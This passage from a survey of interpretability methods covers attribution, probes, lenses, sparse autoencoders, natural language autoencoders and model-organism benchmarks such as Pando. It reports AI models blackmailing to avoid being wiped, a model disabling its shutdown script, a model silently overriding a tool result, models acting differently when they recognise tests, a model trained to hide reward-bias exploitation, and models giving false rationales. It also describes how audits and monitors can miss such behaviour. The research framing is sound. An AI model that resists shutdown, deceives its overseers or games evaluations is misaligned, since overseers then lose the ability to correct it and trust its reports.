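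Later work has tried to compute passage scores with less computation or make them more precise. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by using a smaller model in place of the large one and by scoring large sections before their parts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) compares methods on questions with retrieved documents. LIME and the Shapley methods were about equally faithful, while ContextCite did about half as well or worse, partly because it gave every word of the answer the same scores. With ten documents per question, LIME took an average of 28.7 seconds, including the time to write the answer, and the other methods took about as long.

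In a conversation with an agent, the answer may rest on an earlier message that summarised a search result. Ordinary attribution tends to stop at the summary. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces each message back to the ones before it, which made the links it found 23 to 44 percentage points more accurate with two attention-based scoring methods. With plain attention weights it scored 65.7 to 73.0 out of 100, compared with 65.1 to 67.0 for a version of ContextCite. Attention can therefore help to locate a source, even though it is a weak indicator of how much removing the source would change the answer.

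### Scoring sentences of a chain of thought

Investigators can also ask which sentences of a chain of thought mattered. Deleting one is not a good test, because the model may simply write it again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling instead:

1. Cut the chain of thought just before a sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Do the same from just after the sentence.
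3. From the first set, keep only continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

They applied this to 20 solutions that a model with 14 billion weights wrote for difficult maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence on the final answer than calculations did. An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, had suggested that calculations were more influential, but it doesn't detect the influence of a plan whose results come later.

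Resampling does not require access to the weights, but the model has to accept a partial chain of thought as input and continue it. It also takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so 100 continuations per sentence add up to roughly 14,400 for one solution. That is about 30 million tokens if the continuations average half the length of the original solution.

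Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled a model's text repeatedly until a given sentence's content no longer came back. In their staged scenario, a model learns that a manager is about to wipe it and finds emails about the manager's affair. The four models they tested sometimes resorted to blackmail, and wrote about their own survival first. The content of those sentences stopped coming back after one to four attempts, and removing it hardly changed the choice to blackmail. Removing planning sentences had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues call the survival result a null finding, because a goal that the text does not reveal could still influence the model.

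Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single reasoning step, then continue to write reasoning that doesn't change the answer's probability. Stopping after that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's solution changed the chance of reaching its original final answer. They ran 50 continuations per step on 1,800 maths solutions from each of three small Qwen3 models, with extended reasoning mode off. Each solution had dozens of steps, so this took millions of continuations per model. In the smallest model, only about 2 per cent of steps clearly moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

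Those steps are hard to identify from the text. In one solution, two steps began with a question about a possible mistake, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps, and even the best scored only a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for the task helped much more with wrong solutions than with correct ones.

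A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. If the researcher's model always writes that the question is about 1980, its chance of answering "Bonn" is the same just before that sentence as just after it. Resampling would give the sentence a score of zero, even if the model would answer incorrectly without it. Bogdan and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping only continuations with a different sentence in its place, but there are few of these to compare when the model nearly always writes the same thing.

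### Testing the scores by deletion

These methods often disagree, and the usual way to choose between them is the deletion test. It removes the $k$ highest-scoring parts and measures how far the probability of the original response $R$ falls:

$$\text{drop}_k=\log P(R\mid\text{full input})-\log P(R\mid\text{input without the top }k\text{ parts})$$

In the deletion test, a larger drop is taken as a sign of a better explanation. The insertion test does the reverse, starting with the parts missing and putting the highest-scoring ones back first. The deletion test favours methods that work by deletion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that no method can beat leave-one-out when $k$ is 1, since it has already tried removing each part on its own. Gradient methods can still pass both tests. In Nguyen's experiment, integrated gradients beat random rankings on 91 per cent of the tokens explained in the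 deletion test and 78 per cent in the insertion test, even though its scores did not add up properly.

Deleting words leaves text unlike anything the model normally processes, so the output may change because the text is broken, whichever words are missing. To measure this effect, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept the top-scoring fifth of the words and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. It then checked how often the chosen words preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size.

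Their example is a positive film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", in which attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model's score for "positive" is 0.78 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one. When only those two words remain, the score is 0.72, so they preserve $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)$, or 79 per cent, of the signal. When other words fill the gaps, the score falls to 0.61, and the two words preserve only 39 per cent.

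Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on four English datasets, using 500 examples from each. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the words that attention selected for Llama 3.2 beat random words 86 per cent of the time with deletion but only 43 per cent with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model did better with replacement. In 18 of 56 deletion tests the explanations did worse than random words, though six of those were within three percentage points of an even result. Replacement is not a neutral standard either, because it can produce abnormal text such as "gorgeous a seductive an". A method that does well in both tests is a safer choice than one that does well in only one.

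Other remedies change the model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAR, which retrains the model on inputs with parts missing. Basu and Chakraborty object to a related method, F-Fidelity, because it fine-tunes the model and so tests a different model from the one in use. F-Fidelity also takes hours for each dataset, compared with minutes for their own test. For chains of thought, another remedy is to use text that the model wrote itself. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, while similar sentences that the model had produced in the same context sometimes eliminated the blackmail.

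### Different computations behind the same scores

Even a perfect removal experiment would not show whether the researcher's model had worked out "Bonn" before it wrote "Berlin". Two models that respond identically to every combination of pages get the same scores from leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP, even if they compute their answers differently.

A removal can also score zero while changing a model's final activations a great deal, because the log-odds depend on only one direction in those activations. Chlenski and colleagues compared the final activations before and after each removal in the open-weight models, the only ones whose activations they could read. The size of the change was strongly correlated between models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.84. Its alignment with the direction that decides the answer was much less correlated, with a median $r^2$ of 0.20.

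## Experiments that read or change a model's internal states

The researcher's model may have computed "Bonn" before it wrote "Berlin". An investigator who has the weights and the exact text of step 4 can run the model on that text again, record its activations and look for signs of "Bonn". Finding them would show that the information was present, but not that the model used it. To test whether the output depended on it, the investigator has to change the activations and see what the model then writes.

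### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether the model had registered that the question was about West Germany. They could run the model on a few thousand questions, half about West Germany and half about Germany today, save the activations $h_\ell$ at one layer and fit the formula

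$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h_\ell+b)$$

Fitting chooses the list of numbers $w$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability $p$ that the question is about West Germany. The usual score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen new question about West Germany gets a higher $p$ than a randomly chosen new question about Germany today. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

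A fitted probe takes very little compute to run, so a company could apply it to every token a model produces. But it can only find what its builder labeled, and it may instead learn something that correlates with the labels. If the West German questions all contain a year and the others don't, the probe may learn to detect years. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, give the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail to detect strategic deception. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

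### Lenses

A lens reads a model's internal states without needing labels. The logit lens takes the table of numbers, $W$, that the model uses after its last layer to score each token, and applies it to an earlier layer. If "Bonn" had the highest score at layer 30 and "Berlin" at layer 50, the model probably had the right answer available and then switched to a wrong one. However, the logit lens can rank unrelated tokens highly when an earlier layer represents things differently from the last one.

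The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, adds a translation step. In outline, it computes

$$\text{scores}_\ell=W\,\bar J_\ell\,h_\ell$$

A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each number at layer $\ell$ would change each number later in the network. $\bar J_\ell$ is the average of these tables over many token positions. Without $\bar J_\ell$, the formula is the logit lens.

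Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy tables that spoil the average. Their J++ lens, from October 2026, groups the activations at each layer, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and combines them with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the groups that give poor results. The method also uses relevance propagation in the backward pass and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it brought up the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. They present this as early work, to be taken like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

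These lenses can only rank single tokens, so if "Bonn" ranked near the top, we could not tell whether the model had connected the city with 1980 or had just read its name on the history page.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

The activation at one position is a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers want to split it into parts with recognisable meanings. Neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward steps, seemed poor candidates because one neuron could respond to unrelated things. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous problem case was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

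A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to unpack them. It converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list $f$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(Eh+b),\qquad \hat h=Df+c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables $E$ and $D$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to make $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$ small. The first term penalises a poor copy of $h$, and the second penalises having many active entries in $f$. Each entry of $f$ is a feature. An SAE from 2023 split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

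An SAE can find things that no one would have built a probe for, because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. But a person or another model still has to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most. The features can also have unpredictable gaps in coverage, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

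Circuit tracing connects the features to each other in an attribution graph. It starts from one output token and uses gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to it. For step 4, the graph might lead from the page on the present-day parliament through a feature for capital cities to "Berlin". The links are estimates of cause and effect, and any errors in the SAE also affect them, so an investigator still has to test the links.

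### Patching and steering

Activation patching is one such test. In the Berlin case it could go like this:

1. Run the model on the original text, where it answers "Berlin".
2. Make a copy of the text with an unrelated page of the same length in place of the one on today's parliament. Suppose the model now answers "Bonn". Save its activations.
3. Run the original text again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.
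4. Measure how far the output moves towards "Bonn".

If $m$ is the log-odds of "Bonn" against "Berlin", the usual measure is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{copy}}-m_{\text{original}}}$$

When $m$ is $-2$ on the original, 3 on the copy and 2 after patching, the recovery is 4/5. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the page's influence passes through the network. Like leave-one-out, patching can miss information that the model holds in two places.

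Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_\ell\rightarrow h_\ell+\alpha v$$

The direction is often the difference between the activations on two matched prompts, such as one with a statement that the model is being tested and one without it. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers used this method before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

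Steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction. A strong push in a random direction can also disrupt the output, so experiments need random directions for comparison. A feature that describes the input well may have no effect when a researcher adds it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

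| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | The probability of one property | Correlation |
| Logit lens or J-lens | Activations | A ranking of tokens | Correlation |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A list of active features | Correlation |
| Attribution graph | Features and gradients for one output token | Links from input to output | Estimated cause |
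| Activation patching | Two versions of a text | The change in the output | Cause, tested by replacement |
| Steering | A direction and a strength | The change in the output | Cause, tested by addition |

### Natural language autoencoders

The reading methods in the table give numbers, tokens or features, which a specialist then has to interpret. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which give sentences. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the lower layers of the model, reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

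$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\ell-R(z)\|^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's description of $h_\ell$ and $R(z)$ is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it.

Untouched copies can't do this, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a token writes nonsense about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. They then trained the copies further without supplying correct descriptions. Reinforcement learning made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learned by ordinary regression to get closer to the original activation. A penalty for straying from the starting model helped keep the descriptions readable.

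To measure the quality of the copy, they compare its error with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the error from always guessing the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0}$$

Guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The summaries alone usually scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A more accurate copy of an activation doesn't guarantee a more informative description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions separately. They built five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation would contain, and ran them on NLAs for three Claude models. Scores on all five tests improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test. A language model given the full text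 would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that NLAs beat other methods.

Another worry was that the two models might develop a private code. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers can also use NLAs to change a model's activations. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit", and the NLA descriptions of its activations at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation.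 When they added the difference at sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were garbled.

A second edit is stronger evidence because the new word was not the output the researchers hoped to get. The user asked for an odd number, but the standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd numbers more common than steering with a random direction did. However, small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

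### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

False text can still lead the reconstructor close to the right activation. For example, the description of one passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention, but the name still points to Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions, reconstruction suffered most on average from losing a true claim, less from losing a false claim on a related subject, and least from losing an unrelated false claim. These differences were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Reconstruction kept improving throughout training, while the share of false claims stayed about the same.

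A description with an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance in the activation unexplained, and the single direction that decides between two answers may lie in that fifth. At step 4, a description could cover German politics, search results and the style of a report in detail, leave out "Bonn", and still score almost as well.

The opposite error is also possible, because the verbalizer is itself a language model with considerable knowledge of Germany. If the activation carried only "West Germany", "parliament" and "1980", the verbalizer could infer "Bonn" and include it in its description, even though the researcher's model had not inferred it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make such inferences, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. A linear probe has much less capacity to add information that isn't in the activation.

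They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. Both rules worked in their tests on claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. Whether the rules also work for claims about a model's reasoning is unknown.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs alongside other tools to look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. The model's system card also lists attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles, which are models that answer an investigator's questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's test scores by 10 per cent. An NLA receives no question that could hint at the answer the investigator expects.

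The descriptions helped researchers investigate a bug in which early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". Across five such conversations, the descriptions named the language of the eventual reply long before it began, and rarely named other foreign languages. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

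In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a program, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem and outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but not planned to deceive. A trace alone would show an investigator only that the model had ignored the tool.

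The audit also looked for signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a blackmail test like the one Macar and colleagues staged, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about being tested, but an NLA description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by taking 50 random tokens from each response and counting the response as aware if a grader flagged any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations. The rate was above 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the models never mentioned a test in writing.

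The measure counts a response if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions, which makes it sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5 per cent of responses from such errors alone, close to the 4 per cent the researchers found in real coding sessions. The measure can also miss a lot of awareness. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected less than the model openly expressed in its answers.

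Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards awareness raised it, and steering the model away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although some of the differences were within the noise. The rates are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but the 26 per cent for SWE-bench is not an estimate of how often the model recognised it as a test.

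### An auditing test with a planted motive

In the most demanding test, an automated investigator, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined a model trained to hide its behavior. Anthropic had trained this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The investigator succeeded only if it discovered that the model represented its behavior as exploiting documented biases, so finding that it added chocolate to recipes was not sufficient.

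According to Anthropic, the investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had NLAs but no training data. Without NLAs, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found NLA descriptions that linked this to "known reward model biases". The NLA's training texts did not include the invented study, but both halves of the NLA began as copies of the altered model, so they started with some knowledge of the study.

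Access to the weights can partly make up for missing training data, though the investigator still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. When it could search the documents containing the invented study, it did well without NLAs. NLAs helped it find the motive behind the odd habits, but not noticeably more of the habits themselves. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced text about individual biases but not about reward models, so an investigator who had picked that layer would probably have missed the motive.

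SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

NLAs also take a lot of computation. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the first stage. Reading one activation requires generating about 500 tokens, so reading every token's activation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and long agent runs often exceed that. Anthropic has released the NLA training code and several NLAs for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia (2026) hosts a public demonstration, so outsiders can test the method on those models, though they can't check the Claude results.

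### Disappointing results for sparse autoencoders

SAEs had already disappointed Nanda and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind who spent much of 2024 on them. They expected a classifier built from a few SAE features to hold up better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. When Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, SAEs worked no better than the simple difference in activations between prompts.

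The researchers now think they measured the wrong thing. Their SAEs got better at reconstructing activations from few features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The same criticism applies to an NLA's fraction of variance explained (FVE), so the auditing test is better evidence for NLAs than their FVE is.

Other researchers dispute how general the failure is. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a Stanford web page, links to the AxBench paper, which reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering, and to a reply, which reports that SAEs can outperform those baselines. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) at Anthropic still call SAEs a valuable tool and present a new version that works with averages over whole conversation turns.

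Nanda and colleagues credit SAEs with finding things nobody had specified in advance, such as a hidden goal and internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place. They advise using SAEs when it is unclear what to look for, and otherwise collecting labelled examples and training a probe. In the Berlin case, the investigator already has a candidate, "Bonn", so it would make sense to start with a probe or a lens.

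### How the laboratories changed direction

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up full reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Under its "pragmatic" approach, the team starts with a concrete safety problem, sets a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations.

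Nanda told Wiblin in a podcast interview that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team's assessment that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought, which are the conditions in which multi-agent systems work.

Critics object that this approach will miss discoveries that take longer. One reader commented on the post that hardly anyone can foresee what the most important breakthroughs will lead to, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples of scientists who could not have worked from ten-year plans. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods which must beat black-box baselines on a task survive because they score well, whether or not they produce understanding. It considers NLAs a failure both at beating baselines and at producing understanding.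 The auditing test is a counterexample to the first criticism, since NLAs improved the score there. The second is harder to answer, because an NLA doesn't explain how the model computes anything. Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs, but think that too many researchers already prefer it.

Anthropic made a similar shift a year later, partly for a different reason. Its interpretability team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly aims to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, including in real incidents. It also continues basic research on how models think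 and generalise.

Lindsey argues that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how models reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, DeepMind's solution to the shutdown puzzle will work less often, and tools that read activations will matter more.

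Constant monitoring also carries a risk. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that rewarding models for activations with harmless-looking descriptions could teach them to satisfy the reader, which would make the descriptions less useful in an audit.

### The case that neurons are already legible

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, questioned the reason for building SAEs. He had helped to find the early evidence for superposition, and now thinks that he and others misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. Cammarata also retrained the same kind of image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture. In the last layer, 99 to 100 per cent of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared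 with almost none in the original, which had the same size and training data.

The evidence for language models is more tentative. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He warns that these estimates depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. In 2023 an automated project that he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and standards, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure progress.

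He explains most of the remaining mixtures as growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the texts that activate this neuron would look arbitrary to someone who had not followed its training.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. In one of their tests, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

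Those two works come from the same company. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a partly similar result at Anthropic by using the J-lens to look at what a neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the token "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same each time, although its inputs have nothing in common. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

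According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the field can explain less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because researchers can know what a neuron does without knowing its part in any particular answer.

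The blogger testingthewaters adds that outsiders can't tell whether the results apply to companies' models with secret architectures, and that the field set out to predict behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in those situations. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons involved mostly represented related concepts, which would make it easier to understand how a model reaches "Berlin", but an investigator would still have to find them among more than a million and test them together.

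## Tests on models whose true decision rule is known

Nobody knows for certain why the researcher's model wrote "Berlin", so nobody can check whether an explanation of it is correct. To test explanations against a known answer, researchers train a rule or a hidden aim into a model. They then give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what they trained into it, and check whether the investigator finds it. They call such a model a model organism, a term from biology, where researchers study mice and fruit flies in place of people.

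### How Pando works

For the benchmark *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (April 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 2 billion parameters. Each copy makes one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system breaks the system's rules. Every case has ten named fields, such as a car's price, colour and condition. Five are numbers and five have two possible values.

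The true rule is a randomly chosen decision tree, a set of nested if-then tests on one to four of the fields. Each model trained on 100,000 examples in about a thousand wordings. Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its rule in more than 95 per cent of new cases.

The models also differed in whether and how they were trained to explain their answers. A third learned only to answer yes or no. Another third learned to add the true reason, and the rest learned to add a false one, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the first. The table shows one request that a model classifies as a violation, with the true and false reasons it might give.

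| Field | Value in this request | True rationale | False rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight level | Low | Low | – |
| Logging | Off | Off | – |
| Estimated risk | 90 | Above 70 | – |
| User authorisation | Unauthorised | – | Unauthorised |
| Request complexity | 85 | – | Above 80 |
| User trust score | 22 | – | Below 50 |

The false rationale describes the request accurately, and an unauthorised user with a low trust score sounds like a sensible reason for concern. Someone who saw only this case would have no grounds to doubt the rationale. They would need a second case to discover that the model gives the same answer when the user is authorised.

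The investigator is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten cases with the answers of the model under study, plus the output of at most one tool run on those cases, and writes down a hypothesis about the model's rule. GPT-4.1 then uses that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new cases, and the score is the share it predicts correctly. One of the tools is prefilling, in which the investigator starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model finish the sentence, to get the model's own explanation.

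### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an investigator uses a sparse autoencoder to discover that a model checks whether logging is off. If the model would have given the same reason when asked, the investigator did not need access to its activations, and the discovery should not count as a success for the autoencoder. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they trained the three groups of models to control for it.

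They also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let $A$ be the best accuracy that any predictor could reach on a new case $X$ from the ten labelled examples $D$ and the model's own explanation $V$. Let $A_W$ be the best accuracy it could reach with the tool's output $W$ as well. If $Y$ is the model's answer to the new case, then

$$A\;\le\;A_W\;\le\;A+\sqrt{\frac{I(W;Y\mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

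The term $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new case. A tool can therefore help an ideal investigator only if it supplies information that the examples and the model's own explanation lack.

The first inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the second, the best predictor chooses the more likely answer, so its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between its probability of "yes" and ½. The tool can raise this accuracy by at most the average shift it causes in that probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits that shift in terms of the information.

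The bound is loose because a gain of 5 percentage points requires only $2\times0.05^2=0.005$ nats of information (about 0.007 bits), while a yes-or-no answer can carry up to one bit. The bound also applies only to ideal predictors. GPT-5.1 is not ideal, so a tool could improve its score just by pointing out a pattern that was already visible in the ten examples.

### What the tools added

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for each group of 240 models. Each average has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

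| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points over using the examples alone. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any group. Asking a model that gave false reasons was slightly worse than not asking. Investigators who asked such a model named a false field in 21.8 per cent of cases, compared with 15.2 per cent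 expected by chance.

Gradient methods helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored field-finding with F1, which is high only if the investigator names most of the fields in the rule and few others. Relevance propagation raised F1 from 61.6 without explanations to 78.4. For four-field rules, F1 rose from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8, because predicting decisions also requires the exact thresholds and how the tests combine. Copying the answer of the most similar example gave an accuracy of 59.0 on these rules, so ten examples were too few for any method to recover them. When the investigator had only three examples, relevance propagation raised accuracy by about 10 points, averaged over all rules.

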